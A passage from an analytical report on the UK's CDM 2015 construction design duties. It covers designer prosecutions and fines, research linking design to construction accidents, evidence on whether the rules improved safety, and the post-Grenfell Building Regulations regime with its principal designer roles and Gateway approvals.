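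Paul Humphries Architects Ltd was the principal designer for a timber-framed extension to a residential home, where an inspection found that a fire could have put 80 residents at risk. The firm pleaded guilty to two breaches of regulation 11 of CDM 2015, and the court fined it £20,000, according to DAC Beachcroft's *HSE Shine The Spotlight On Principal Designers* (2019). This was 13 times Minchella's fine for a similar danger. The 2016 guideline probably explains some of the difference, but the size of the two firms may also explain some of it.

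Quadra Built Environment Consultancy was the principal designer at the Weymouth hotel. A jury convicted it under regulation 11, and the judge fined it £60,000. HSE said that during planning and design the company had failed to properly assess the risk of objects falling on people. The principal contractor pleaded guilty and was fined £160,000.

The largest fines in a recent design case came from a prosecution that did not use CDM 2015. On 2 October 2018, a 130-kilogram window fell from the 26th floor of the Corniche, a London development, and killed Mick Ferris, a coach driver on his break. HSE's *Two major companies sentenced over death of man killed by window falling* explains that an early design change made the penthouse windows open outwards, so any that came loose would fall towards a pedestrian area. The windows' safety depended on one restrictor held in by a single screw. A window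 had already fallen in 2017, narrowly missing two workers. The two companies sentenced relied too much on a small sign telling residents to close the windows.

St James Group was the developer, principal designer and principal contractor, and Lindner Prater designed the windows. After a five-week trial, a jury convicted both of breaching section 3(1) of the 1974 Act. In September 2026 the court fined St James £1 million and Lindner Prater £300,000, and ordered each to pay £125,000 in costs.

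HSE has not explained why it chose that charge, but regulation 9 would have been hard to apply. Someone walking past finished flats is probably not in any of the groups that regulation protects, whereas section 3 covers anyone a business puts at risk.

### Who is prosecuted under CDM 2015

Wustemann (2026), writing for the accident prevention charity RoSPA, counts more than 200 prosecutions and £16 million in penalties. The penalty figure is out of date, because HASpod (2019), a firm that sells safety documents, had already counted £16.3 million from 191 convictions by its November 2023 update. Later fines in two cases, the Weymouth hotel case and the one reported in HSE's *Construction company and roofing contractor fined thousands after worker sustained life-changing injuries*, bring the total to at least £17.3 million.

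HASpod gives an average fine of about £85,500, but this includes convictions that led to no fine. The average of the 174 fines alone is about £93,800. The table groups its 191 entries by the duty breached.

| Duty breached | Convictions |
|---|---|
| Principal contractor's management of the building work (regulation 13) | 72 |
| Contractor's management of its own work (regulation 15) | 48 |
| Specific site safeguards, such as stable structures and safe excavations (regulations 16 to 35) | 54 |
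| Client's duties (regulations 4 and 6) | 14 |
| Principal designer's duties (regulation 11) | 1 |
| Designer's duties (regulation 9) | 0 |
| General duties and the construction phase plan (regulations 8 and 12) | 2 |

Wustemann gives the shares for the first two rows as 37 and 25 per cent. The principal designer's share is about 0.5 per cent, and the only entry for that role is a £10,000 fine from 2018.

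These are counts of breaches, so one company can appear several times. They are also incomplete. Paul Humphries Architects was convicted in 2019 of breaching regulation 11, but HASpod's table has no entry under that regulation for that year. The Quadra and Glovers Court cases came after the table ends. Convictions for bad design under the 1974 Act, such as Lindner Prater's, do not count as CDM cases. A new count would also be incomplete, because HSE's *Public register of convictions* keeps an organisation's record for only ten years, and the earliest cases under CDM 2015 are now older than that.

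Even so, designers would make up a tiny share if every known case were added. Their share was somewhat larger under the previous regulations, CDM 2007. Peter Gotch (2021), posting on a forum for safety professionals, counted about 300 convictions under those regulations, of which 14 involved designers or co-ordinators. Only four of the 14 were for breaches of the designer's own duties, and six were for failing to notify HSE of a project. Gotch advised a colleague preparing a training talk not to rely on the threat of prosecution.

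### Why so few designers

The evidence suggests that good compliance does not explain the low number of prosecutions. When HSE inspectors met designers and planning supervisors at 122 sites in April 2004, they judged that 60 per cent had adequate or good knowledge of their duties and 40 per cent did not. HSE presented this as progress. HSE's 2023 study of principal designers also found many gaps. In the British Safety Council's *CDM prosecutions*, two lawyers at Pinsent Masons concluded that the study would do little to persuade HSE that it could prosecute less.

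The difficulty of proof is a better explanation for why designers are prosecuted less often than contractors. An unguarded roof is easy to photograph, and in 2024 members of the public sent HSE pictures of people working on a London roof with nothing to stop them falling. HSE prosecuted the contractor and its director. A passer-by can't see that an architect rejected a safer roof three years earlier, so an investigator has to find out who made the decision, what they knew and what else they could have drawn. The Corniche investigation involved thousands of documents, and the sentences came almost eight years after the death. The gap in the law that R v Paul Wurth SA exposed cannot be the reason, because Parliament closed it in 2000.

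Research in Ireland, whose rules came from the same EU directive, suggests that investigators may also miss design failures because of where they look. Dalton (2003), in *An examination of dutyholder responsibilities*, asked inspectors which failures had contributed to fatal construction accidents between 1997 and 2002. They attributed almost half the failures to contractors and 3 per cent to designers. Yet when inspectors visited design offices in 2001 and 2002, they gave only 15 per cent of designers more than five out of ten for their efforts to improve safety.

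Dalton gives several reasons for the mismatch. Inspectors got most of their information from the contractor and workers on site and had little access to designers. The rules also described contractors' duties in much more detail, so contractors' failures were easier to name. Dalton recommended that inspectors trace each failure on site back to earlier decisions. The study covered only 83 deaths and recorded inspectors' opinions, so the 3 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often design contributes to accidents, though it is better evidence of how inspectors explained them.

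HSE's priorities also affect who is prosecuted. DAC Beachcroft wrote in 2019 that HSE had tended to focus on contractors after serious incidents. Vesma was convicted while HSE was paying more attention to designers, and HSE's 2019/20 business plan made principal designers a priority. But HASpod's table shows no conviction under regulation 11 between then and July 2023, so a change of priorities was not enough to produce more prosecutions.

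Some of the imbalance is also reasonable, because contractors are in control when most people get hurt, and a bad design often injures someone only if the contractor fails too. But that cannot explain a count of zero under regulation 9. Most likely, inspectors start with the site, find a contractor's breach that is easy to prove, and have little reason to spend years investigating the design as well.

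The threat of a fine is therefore a weak reason to design safely. In the earlier roof plant example, the plant had about a 0.4 per cent chance of causing a death over 20 years, and moving it to the ground would have cost £15,000. Leaving it on the roof would save the client that £15,000, and the architect's expected fine would be only £480 even if every such death led to a £120,000 fine.

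## Whether the duties have made construction safer

Prosecution is too rare to frighten many architects. If the duties have made building work safer, it is probably by changing how designers see their job, which is harder to measure than fines. People who argue about this tend to confuse three questions: how often design contributes to accidents, whether the regulations changed what designers draw, and whether fewer people got hurt as a result. Even if design contributed to half of all deaths on site, the regulations might have added paperwork without changing any designs.

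### The 60 per cent figure

Supporters of design duties often say that about 60 per cent of fatal construction accidents arise from decisions made before work reaches the site. The figure goes back to *From Drawing Board to Building Site* (1991), a short European report by Pierre Lorent, who worked for a Belgian committee on construction safety. He combined six national studies from 1987, covering Britain, France, the Netherlands, Belgium, Italy and West Germany. Only the Italian and German studies have safety in their titles. The others are about working conditions more generally, and much of the report is about the money that poor planning wastes.

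According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Enhancing Safety Before Breaking Ground* (2008), the 60 per cent figure came from a review of construction deaths and was an "initial attempt" to measure their link with design. The figure covers shortcomings in how the work was organised as well as in the design. A common breakdown attributes about a third of accidents to design and another third to the contractor's planning, so the architect's share is much smaller than 60 per cent.

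People have also made stronger claims from the figure as they repeated it. *Construction Safety Design Relevance* gives it as the share of deaths that better measures during design or preparation could have avoided, and cites the preamble of the EU directive. But the preamble says only that poor early choices "played a part" in more than half of accidents. This is a weaker claim, because a bad early decision can play a part in an accident that would have happened anyway. Other writers have blamed design alone for two thirds of accidents.

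Whatever the right number was, it was based on deaths that happened before the directive existed. It therefore can't show that the design duties worked, though it may show that there was a problem for them to solve.

### One hundred British accidents

HSE's *Causal factors in construction accidents* (2003), by researchers at Loughborough University and UMIST in Manchester, examined 100 accidents individually. The researchers interviewed the injured person and a supervisor, inspected the scene if it still existed, and read any risk assessment. A construction specialist and an ergonomist then reviewed each case together. The team also asked whether four kinds of designer could have reduced the risk.

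| Type of designer | Likely to have reduced the risk | May have reduced it | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent works (architects and engineers) | 25 | 22 | 53 |
| Materials and packaging | 17 | 18 | 65 |
| Temporary works (scaffolds, moulds and props) | 26 | 10 | 64 |
| Tools, plant and protective equipment | 35 | 25 | 40 |

The claim that a different design could have helped in "almost half" of accidents comes from the first row. The researchers thought a design change was likely to have helped in only 25 of those cases and might have helped in the other 22. One accident can count in several rows.

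The team's main idea for architects and engineers was to have more of the building assembled before it reaches the site. One plumber broke his elbow climbing down from a scaffold tower after connecting pipes above a suspended ceiling. The team suggested that pre-assembled pipework would have greatly reduced or removed the risk.

Equipment designers had the most opportunities to help, in 60 of the 100 accidents. CDM 2015 covers a product only if someone designs it for a particular structure, so the maker of a standard scaffold tower has no duty under regulation 9. The regulations put their explicit design duties on the architect, who had fewer opportunities.

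The researchers had agreed not to study any accident that HSE might investigate, so most of the injuries in their sample were minor, although they judged that more than a third of the accidents could have killed someone. They acknowledge that serious accidents may have different causes and that the sample may under-represent falls from height. Nearly all the accidents they studied also happened on sites run by large contractors, whereas most construction deaths happen on small sites.

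A second analysis in the same report, covering the 30 accidents with the best information about earlier decisions, produced a very different result. The researchers found that a designer's decision had contributed in three cases and poor construction planning in 19. They warned that the figure of three could "seriously mislead", because they had trouble getting information from designers. Many designers were hard to trace, some were defensive, and others were surprised to be asked about an accident in which they thought they had played no part. Halfway through the project, the team largely stopped trying to find the people involved and interviewed independent experts instead.

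The 47 per cent and 10 per cent results measure different things, because a designer who could have made a job safer may have done nothing to make it dangerous.

### American deaths

The best-known American study has the same split. It began as a doctoral dissertation in 2004, and Behm (2006), in *An Analysis of Construction Accidents from a Design Perspective*, summarises the results. Michael Behm, a safety researcher, read 450 official reports on construction accidents. Of these, 224 were investigations of deaths by NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute. The other 226 were inspection reports on deaths and disabling injuries from state safety regulators in California, Oregon and Washington. He asked three questions about each:

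1. Did the permanent features of the structure contribute to the accident?
2. Would a design suggestion that was already in the published literature have reduced the risk?
3. Would any other change to the design have reduced it?

One "yes" was enough to link the accident to design.

| Result ("maybe" answers in brackets) | NIOSH: 224 deaths | State regulators: 226 deaths and injuries |
|---|---|---|
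| Permanent features contributed | 10 (0) | 4 (8) |
| A published suggestion would have helped | 78 (6) | 40 (4) |
| A new suggestion would have helped | 42 (0) | 27 (4) |
| Linked to design overall | 88 (6) | 48 (9) |

Behm linked 94 of the 224 deaths (42 per cent) to design, including those where the link was only possible. Other researchers usually quote this figure. The structure's own features contributed to only 10 of the 224 deaths (4.5 per cent).

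The overall share was 25 per cent for the state regulators' cases. Behm attributes the difference mainly to the reports. NIOSH investigates to find ways of preventing deaths, so its reports contain more about causes, while state inspectors check whether an employer broke the rules. But NIOSH also chooses which deaths to investigate, and it had recently given priority to groups such as roofers and steel erectors. Nearly half of the accidents Behm linked to design were falls, so a set of reports with extra roofers will tend to make design look more important.

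His idea of a link was broad. In one case, a worker fell 40 feet inside a storage tank because his scaffold's rope broke. Someone had burned the rope, probably while welding brackets for a safety cable above it, and US rules prohibited that kind of work around such a scaffold. Behm linked the death to design because anchor points built into the tank would have made the welding unnecessary. He is right about that, but most people would not say the tank's designer caused the accident.

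His most common suggestion, applied in 70 cases, was to design permanent holes or attachments for lifelines, guardrails and scaffolding. This makes it easier for the contractor to protect people, but the drop remains, and a lifeline only works if the worker clips on. In 16 cases he suggested printing the local utility company's contact details on the drawings. In British terms, many of these measures are near the bottom of the general principles of prevention.

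Comparing the British share, 47 per cent, with the American share, 42 per cent, cannot show whether the duties worked, even though British designers had explicit safety duties by then and American designers did not. The British study covered mostly minor injuries, the American study covered deaths, and the researchers used different tests.

Australian figures are in the same range. *Prevention through design* (Lingard, Cooke and colleagues, 2013) cites a national review in which 37 per cent of 210 workplace deaths, not all of them in construction, definitely or probably involved design. A later study put the share for construction deaths at 44 per cent, though it was not always clear whether the fault lay in the design of the building, the equipment or the method of work.

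### The problem of hindsight

All these studies start with an accident and work backwards. A reviewer who reads that a man fell through a skylight knows, as the architect did not, which of the building's thousands of details mattered. The reviewer's job is also easier because it only requires finding one change that would have prevented one accident. Nobody asks what the change would have cost or how many buildings with the same detail have never hurt anyone.

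The reviewer also does not have to face the consequences of the alternative design, which may have its own dangers. Lingard and colleagues mention a composite roof panel that reduces work at height during installation but increases the risk of a fall during later maintenance. They also followed the rebuilding of a fire-damaged food factory in Melbourne, where the design team added a fire wall to meet the building code after construction had started. Workers built the wall, then demolished parts of it to make larger openings for the machinery. The installer later said that the openings could have been 40 per cent smaller, so workers had to fill them in again, in the cramped space around the installed machinery. The fire wall was meant to protect the factory's users, but adding it made the job more dangerous for the builders, whom regulation 9 also protects.

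The best reply to the hindsight objection is that the hazards are familiar. Regulation 9 covers foreseeable risks, and falls from roofs are foreseeable without hindsight. Behm's second question partly tests this reply, because the published suggestions date from 1996 and 1997 and the state regulators' reports from 2000 to 2002. In 40 of those 226 cases, or 18 per cent, a design measure that he judged would have reduced the risk was therefore in print beforehand. However, he knew how each accident had ended when he chose the measure.

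Behm worked alone, and he recommended that later studies use a second reviewer and a panel of experts. According to Lingard and colleagues, an expert panel later reviewed some of the same deaths and supported his findings. The panel's agreement reduces the concern that his judgement was unusual, but it does less to address hindsight bias if the panel also knew who had died and how.

Incomplete records also weaken the evidence. Behm (2004), in *Establishing the Link between Construction Fatalities and Disabling Injuries*, notes that the state regulators' files lacked the architects' drawings and any interviews with designers about their plans, so he could not check what options the designers had considered or why they had rejected them.

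In a fairer test, reviewers would mark the dangerous features on drawings for many projects, without knowing which projects had a serious accident and which did not. If the marked features were much more common in the projects with accidents, hindsight could not explain the difference.

It would be unfair to convict an architect because a reviewer later thought of something better, but for policy, studying past accidents is a good way to find out where prevention is possible. On this evidence, designers probably have a real chance to reduce the risk in between a quarter and a half of serious accidents. They appear to have identifiably helped cause a much smaller share.

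### Whether designers changed what they draw

The early signs were poor. The Loughborough and UMIST team found that many designers were still failing to deal with the safety implications of their designs, years after CDM 1994 required them to. The National Audit Office's *The Health and Safety Executive* (2004) found that designers could do more early in a project, and that clients, some of them public bodies, did not always give safety enough thought when awarding contracts.

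HSE prepared better to evaluate CDM 2007. It commissioned a baseline study of how the industry worked under the old rules and published the resulting indicators as a point of comparison for a later evaluation. HSENI, Northern Ireland's safety regulator, describes that evaluation as one of the largest of its kind.

The main results are in *Evaluation of the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2007*, published in 2012 by the regulator, HSE. It found that design, management and site practices had improved between 2006 and 2010, and that CDM 2007 had "gone a long way" to meeting its objectives. HSE lists the remaining concerns as competence checks, coordination and bureaucracy. HSE's earlier pilot study found a similar pattern, with three objectives met and two partly met. Every contractor in the pilot reported extra costs from the regulations, while some clients and designers reported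 none.

This is the best evidence that any version of the regulations changed what people do, because it covers the periods before and after the new rules took effect. But it has no comparison group of projects that were not subject to the new rules. The period also includes the 2008 recession, which changed how much was built and who built it. Much of the evidence also comes from people in the industry describing their own practice.

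The evidence on CDM 2015 is thinner. Ndekugri and colleagues point out that no research into possible side effects supported the decision to replace the CDM co-ordinator with the principal designer. In 2017, two trade magazines surveyed 310 people, most of them in safety-related jobs. Construction Management reported that 46 per cent rated compliance with CDM 2015 as good or excellent, compared with 53 per cent for CDM 2007, as they remembered it. Only about a quarter thought principal designers were following the 2015 rules. The largest group, 39 per cent, saw a mixture of the old and new ways of working.

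The seven-point gap is weak evidence that things had got worse. Respondents were comparing the present with what they remembered, and many had a stake in the answer. The sample included 105 CDM advisers or consultants but only 18 designers, and CDM 2015 had abolished the co-ordinator's job that some of those advisers used to do. Among the 106 members of the Association for Project Safety, the gap was 13 points, with 43 per cent for the new rules and 56 per cent for the old. If everyone answered both questions, the gap among the other 204 respondents was only about four points.

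Construction Management also reported that the survey found no apparent effect on the accident rate, but a survey of opinions two years after the law changed couldn't have established whether there was one.

A review by the Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE), first published in 2019 and updated for 2020, was more favourable. It found that the industry had generally accepted CDM 2015 and that more architects and engineers were willing to be principal designers. But it found little or no compliance at the lower end of the market for work on people's homes.

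HSE's own two reviews of CDM 2015 both recommended keeping it. HSE signed off the first in October 2019 and published it in September 2020. The second came out in 2026. Construction Management's *CDM 2015 'remains fit for purpose', concludes HSE review* quotes the second review's conclusion that the overall objectives "are still being met". That review also found that simpler guidance had helped compliance moderately and that the remaining gaps did not justify changing the law.

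Some of those gaps are large. Gooding, a risk consultant writing for the professional body IIRSM, reports that many clients still think they can delegate all their safety duties, and that outside advisers sometimes encourage the mistake. Some principal designers offer a cheap service after a short training course. On projects that combine these problems with the late appointments and copied paperwork, the role seems unlikely to change many designs. HSE's 2023 study of principal designers found similar gaps. Gooding also says the 2026 review found measurable improvements in coordination.

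The solicitor Evans, in *CDM 2015 review*, interprets the 2026 review as showing that the legal framework is sound and that the problem is how well people carry out their duties. That may be right, but HSE's main explanation for the problems with CDM 2007 was the same. The rules are now in their third version and still draw the same complaints about paperwork and late coordination, which makes it less convincing to blame the people who apply them. The wording of the British rules is probably not the whole problem either. Martínez-Aires, López-Alonso and colleagues (2024), in *Occupational risk prevention in the European Union construction sector*, reviewed 30 years of the directive and found that managing prevention early in a project "remains a persistent challenge".

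The Chartered Institute of Building, a professional body for construction managers, opened its own survey in April 2026. The chair of its safety panel told the British Safety Council, in *Constant source of frustration* (2026), that many designers, contractors and clients were unsure who was responsible for what. The institute planned to use the answers in recommendations to HSE and policymakers. Like the 2017 survey, this one can measure confusion quite well, but not how many drawings are different because of the regulations, which would require comparing the drawings.

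### Whether fewer people were hurt

Construction has become safer since 2015. Wustemann reports that self-reported injuries fell from 3,080 per 100,000 workers in 2015 to 2,500 in 2025, a drop of 19 per cent. (Workers report these injuries in a survey, so the figure does not depend on employers reporting them.) A general change in working life is unlikely to explain the drop, because there was no similar fall across the economy as a whole. Better enforcement is also an unlikely explanation, because resources for inspection shrank over the same period.

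Something about construction therefore seems to have improved. The cause could be CDM 2015, but it could also be more factory-made components, better equipment or a different mix of work. Wustemann himself calls the contribution of CDM, or of any regulations, debatable.

The comparison is even weaker for the designer's duty. Designers already had explicit duties under CDM 2007, and had had them in some form since 1995. The 2015 changes mainly affected who coordinated the design and whether householders' projects were covered. A fall in injuries after 2015 might reflect those changes, but it can't show what would have happened if designers had never had a duty.

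The effect of design duties is also hard to measure because a safer design may not prevent an injury until decades later. The sports hall's architect might choose a stronger rooflight in 2016 that saves a life in 2041. Some of the people who benefit are missing from construction's figures, because injuries to window cleaners or office workers normally count under other industries. Injury rates on building sites could therefore understate what design duties achieve.

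Deaths are easier to count than injuries, but there are too few of them to show much about whether construction has become safer. According to the British Safety Council, 35 construction workers died in 2021/22 and 45 in 2022/23. If deaths happen independently, a difference of 10 between two such years is unremarkable, because chance alone moves each year's count by roughly its square root, or about six for a count of 40.

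Both counts are far below the 105 deaths of 2000/01, which is encouraging. However, CDM 1994 had already been in force for more than five years by then. Deaths rose by 31 per cent that year, and midway through it the government strengthened the designer's duty by closing the gap that *R v Paul Wurth SA* had exposed. It would be wrong to blame the amendment for the rise because of its timing, and wrong for the same reason to credit a later revision with a fall that followed it.

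A rough calculation shows how hard the effect would be to see. Suppose design matters in 42 per cent of deaths, the duties lead to a safer design in half of those cases, and the safer design prevents the death half the time. The share of deaths prevented is:

0.42 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.1

With 40 deaths a year, that would save about four lives a year, which is well worth having. To tell a fall from 40 to 36 apart from chance, though, the four deaths should be at least twice the standard error of the difference between the two averages. Over *n* years before the change and *n* years after it, this means:

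4 ≥ 2 × √(40/*n* + 36/*n*), so *n* ≥ 19

Detecting a worthwhile effect in Britain's national death count would take 19 years of figures on each side of a new version of the regulations, with nothing else changing in that time. The three versions came into force 12 and then 8 years apart. The count could therefore show no effect even if the duties had a worthwhile one, so the lack of a visible effect is not evidence that they don't work.

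### A comparison that could tell

A convincing study would compare injuries on similar building work with and without the duties, before and after they began. Australia comes close to allowing this comparison. When Lingard and colleagues did their research, the state of Victoria required designers to protect the people who would use a building as a workplace, but not the people who built it. The Australian Capital Territory's 2011 law covered both groups. If the wider duty works, injuries to builders should have fallen faster in the territory after 2011 than in Victoria. Because the territory is small, its figures would be noisy, so a study would be better if it also included other states that adopted the same model law.

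Britain had a similar opportunity in 2015, when the regulations first gave householders duties as clients. Researchers could have compared injuries on domestic and commercial jobs before and after the change. But ICE found so little compliance at the bottom of the domestic market that a poor result might have shown only that small builders had ignored the rules.

Another approach is to compare different kinds of accident within the industry. Design strongly affects whether people fall through fragile roofs but has much less effect on whether they trip over tools left lying around. If designers' duties are preventing accidents, falls through roofs should decline faster than trips. Both happen in the same recessions and under the same inspectors, so these factors would explain little of any difference between them. New site precautions, such as better safety nets, could also reduce falls more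 than trips, so a study would have to allow for them.

Any of this would require accident records with more detail about design. British records seem to have the weakness that Dalton found in Ireland. An earlier analysis of HSE inspectors' data found poor construction planning in 29 per cent of cases, while the Loughborough and UMIST researchers found it in 63 per cent of the 30 accidents they traced back themselves. Behm recommended that investigators routinely ask whether a different design could have prevented the accident.

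## How the approach was carried into building safety and online services

Parliament has extended this way of dividing responsibility to new kinds of harm without firm evidence that it works in construction. After a fire killed 72 people at Grenfell Tower in London in 2017, clients, designers and contractors in England acquired a second set of duties, for meeting building standards, under rules that copied CDM's roles almost exactly. Meanwhile, a law professor and a former civil servant were using the 1974 Act as a model for making social media companies accountable for harm to their users, though their proposal borrowed only the general idea of a duty of care.

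### Grenfell Tower

The Kensington and Chelsea Tenant Management Organisation (TMO), which managed the borough's council housing, refurbished Grenfell Tower between 2012 and 2016. The council paid, but the TMO was the client, according to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2024). The builders covered the outside with insulation and aluminium panels that had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns easily. In *The refurbishment of Grenfell Tower* (2024), part of its final report, the inquiry concluded that the choice of these panels was the main reason the fire spread so fast.

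Studio E, the architect, had originally specified zinc. According to Dezeen, the TMO switched to the aluminium panels to save money, and Studio E argued at the inquiry that its job was to guide the building's appearance while others dealt with fire safety. The inquiry disagreed and, as Building reported, held the architect responsible for the design of the outside wall and its materials. Studio E therefore had to check whether the panels complied with the Building Regulations, whoever had asked for them, and should have warned the client that they were dangerous.

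Rydon, the principal contractor, had agreed to design and build the refurbishment. CMS's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Final Report* quotes the finding that Rydon assumed "someone else was responsible for matters affecting fire safety". The inquiry also called Rydon complacent about the need for fire engineering advice, according to Construction Management's *Grenfell Inquiry*. Harley, the cladding subcontractor, thought that others on the project, and ultimately the council's building control officers, would make sure the design was safe, but the officers did not catch the mistakes. Exova, the fire engineer, never completed a fire safety strategy for the refurbished building, and the inquiry criticised the TMO for paying too little attention to Exova's work.

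In January 2020 the inquiry's lead counsel, Richard Millett, accused the companies of a "merry-go-round of buck-passing", as Heath recalls in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 47*. The final report used the same phrase, according to Scottish Construction Now's *Grenfell*.

The client, designers and contractors on the Grenfell Tower refurbishment already had duties under CDM. CDM 2007 applied until April 2015, and CDM 2015 covered the last part of the project. Giving everyone a duty doesn't stop each of them from relying on someone else. But the designer's duty does not cover people living in a finished home, so the fire was not simply a failure of CDM.

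The residents' protection came from the Building Regulations, which required the outside walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire". The main rule was that building work "shall be carried out so that it complies", without stating by whom. Whoever proposed to do the work had to apply for approval, and breaking the regulations was an offence, but the rule did not divide the job of checking among the client, the architect and the contractor.

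### Familiar names, different duties

The Building Safety Act 2022 gave ministers the power to divide that job, and they used it in the Building Regulations etc. (Amendment) (England) Regulations 2023, which took effect that October. These regulations reuse the CDM titles of client, designer, contractor, principal designer and principal contractor. They apply to nearly all work that needs building control approval, including ordinary house extensions.

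The client must make suitable arrangements for the project to comply with the Building Regulations. If there is more than one contractor, the client must also appoint a principal designer and a principal contractor. Designers and contractors must each take all reasonable steps to make their own work comply. The principal designer coordinates the design work so that a building built to the design would comply, and the principal contractor coordinates the building work.

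| | CDM 2015 | Building Regulations in England since October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To protect people's health and safety during and after construction | To make the finished work meet building standards |
| Designer's main duty | Eliminate or reduce foreseeable risks so far as is reasonably practicable | Take all reasonable steps to ensure that work built to the design would comply |
| What the principal designer must control | The pre-construction phase | The design work |
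| Residents of a finished home | Mostly outside the designer's duty | Protected through the standards |
| What competence means for an individual | Skills, knowledge and experience | Skills, knowledge, experience and behaviours |
| Who enforces | HSE on most sites | Local authorities, or the Building Safety Regulator for higher-risk buildings |

The second row shows the most important change. CDM requires a designer to look for risks, whereas the new rules require the designer to meet a standard that somebody else has written. The new duty is easier to check, but how well it works depends on the quality of the standard and the official guidance.

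The guidance was part of the problem at Grenfell. One paragraph classified the outside of a tall building's wall by its surface, and another set a standard of limited combustibility for insulation and filler materials. The inquiry concluded that neither paragraph covered the core of a cladding panel. So a designer could have followed both and still produced a wall that broke the regulations. Most witnesses who gave evidence about the design either thought the project had followed this guidance or did not know how it was meant to comply.

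A designer who relied on guidance like that today might well argue that they had taken all reasonable steps. CDM's test, whether the design creates a foreseeable risk, would have been a better one for a plastic core. The regulator has since consulted on changes to the guidance, and the UK government expects recommendations by March 2027 (*Progress report September 2026*, 2026).

### Extra checks on higher-risk buildings

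The rules are stricter for higher-risk buildings. These are usually at least 18 metres or seven storeys high and contain at least two homes (EconoTimes, *UK Opens Building Safety Review as Housing Delivery Faces Scrutiny*, 2026). Hospitals and care homes of that height also count during design and construction.

The largest addition is approval in advance by the Building Safety Regulator, which the 2022 Act created. Gateway 1 deals with fire safety at the planning stage. At Gateway 2, the regulator must approve the design before builders can start. The team must go back to the regulator if it wants to make an important change during construction. At Gateway 3, the regulator checks the completed work, and it is an offence to let residents move into a new building before the regulator has issued a certificate.

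CDM has no equivalent to the gateways. HSE does not approve designs, and an inspector may never look at one. The gateways give an outsider a chance to notice when each firm has left a question to the others, but that depends on the regulator asking the right questions. Building control officers had the same chance at Grenfell but did not catch the problem.

The application still does not have to include a fire safety strategy, the document that nobody finished at Grenfell. The government originally said that it did, but later corrected this. According to the UK government's *Annual Report February 2026* (2026), applicants must supply other fire safety documents, including a fire and emergency file and a statement of how the building will comply. The government plans to require the strategy in 2029, partly because there are too few qualified fire engineers to write these strategies.

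The client must also check competence more carefully by asking, before it appoints a firm to work on a higher-risk building, about any serious enforcement action against the firm in the previous five years. The inquiry recommended going further, with a licence for principal contractors and a statement from a senior manager at the principal designer that the firm had taken all reasonable steps to make the design safe. The government accepted both recommendations, but in September 2026 it was still reviewing how to carry them out.

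The last addition is the golden thread, a digital record of how the building was designed and built and how to keep it safe. The project team must keep this record up to date during the work and hand it over at the end. The building's "accountable person", usually the owner or manager of the shared parts, must then maintain the record and manage fire and structural risks for as long as people live there.

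The accountable person has a continuing duty to use the golden thread, and the regulator can check that they do. This addresses a weakness of CDM's health and safety file, which an owner can keep for years without using. Inside Housing's *How building safety managers can navigate Gateway 3 smoothly* describes the final approval as a test of record-keeping. That description is fair but also worrying, because a bad building can have good records, as CDM's history of paperwork suggests.

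### One title, two jobs

A building project in England can now have two principal designers, one under CDM and one under the Building Regulations. The client may give both jobs to the same firm, which avoids a gap between them, but a firm that knows how to prevent falls from a roof may know little about how fire spreads through a wall.

Because the two roles share the name "principal designer", a client can easily think that one appointment covers both, and a contract that uses the term is ambiguous. Giving the roles different titles would have had no disadvantage, although it is often sensible for one firm to coordinate both aspects of a design. The government now says it is considering how to clarify duty holders' roles.

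### Delays

Gateway 2 was supposed to take 12 weeks for a new building. Between October 2023 and March 2025 it took nine months on average, according to CMS's *Building Safety Act Review* (2026). A House of Lords inquiry called the delays unacceptable. After new management and changes to the process, the wait for new schemes fell to about 13 weeks by February 2026. Construction Enquirer's *BSR turns the tide as approvals outpace new home applications* (2026) reported that by June the regulator was deciding applications for new homes faster than they arrived.

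Repairs to existing buildings have been a harder problem. Loc (2026), in *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow*, put the regulator's approval time at 33 weeks in October. At the end of July, the UK government was monitoring 4,697 residential buildings with unsafe cladding, and work had not started on 2,146 of them. Slow approval is only one cause of that backlog, but it can leave dangerous cladding in place for longer, even though the check exists to keep such cladding off buildings. In November, Simmons (2026), in *Gateway Two delays drive up costs and prolong insurance claims*, still complained that uncertainty over approvals left insurers paying for temporary homes and lost rent.

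It is difficult to tell how much the delays have improved safety. According to the solicitor Tresham, the regulator had approved only 31 per cent of applications for building work by August 2025, and took the low figure as evidence that the system was stopping unsafe buildings. Some of the refused designs probably were unsafe, but an application can also fail because documents are missing, and the approval rate does not show how many failed for each reason.

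### Plans for a single regulator

The inquiry's first recommendation was to bring construction regulation under one body. The government published its plans in December 2025 and its response to the consultation in July 2026. It intends to build the new body on the Building Safety Regulator, and in 2026 it moved that regulator out of HSE as a first step. Parliament still has to pass the legislation, so the new body is unlikely to start work before 2028.

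For higher-risk buildings, the move has made one problem worse. Until January 2026, one organisation was responsible for both kinds of principal designer. Now HSE enforces the duties under CDM, and the separate regulator enforces those under the Building Regulations. Benn, Metcalfe and Jinadu (2026), in *Talking Point*, list the functions planned for the single regulator. CDM is not among them, so a reform meant to reduce fragmentation may leave this split in place, although the government has not finalised the list.

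The new regulator is also due to take over construction products. CDM's roles do not cover these well, because the maker of a standard cladding panel or catalogue rooflight has no role in the project. The inquiry found that Arconic, which made Grenfell's panels, had deliberately concealed how dangerous they were in the form used there. Arconic rejects the finding. Architects still have to check products, but that duty is a poor remedy when a manufacturer withholds its test results.

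Metcalfe says about two thirds of construction products are unregulated. The government proposes to make the manufacturers of these unregulated products assess the risks of the intended use, and eliminate or control them, before sale. Section 6 of the 1974 Act already requires something close to this for equipment used at work. CDM's roles were fairly easy to copy into the building safety regime because the same people were already working on the same projects, but the regime needed a separate duty for the firms that supply products to all those projects.

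### A duty of care for social media

In 2018 Lorna Woods and William Perrin proposed a duty of care for social media companies in a series of blog posts for the charity Carnegie UK Trust. Woods is a professor of internet law at the University of Essex, and Perrin is a former civil servant who helped create Ofcom, the communications regulator. They published their full report, *Online harm reduction*, in 2019.

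They compared a social network to a public place such as a bar or a theme park. A company that runs a theme park chooses the layout, the opening hours and the number of staff, and it has to take reasonable care that visitors don't get hurt, even though it didn't invite any particular troublemaker. A social media company has even more control, because it decides who can contact whom, which posts its software recommends and how many people deal with complaints.

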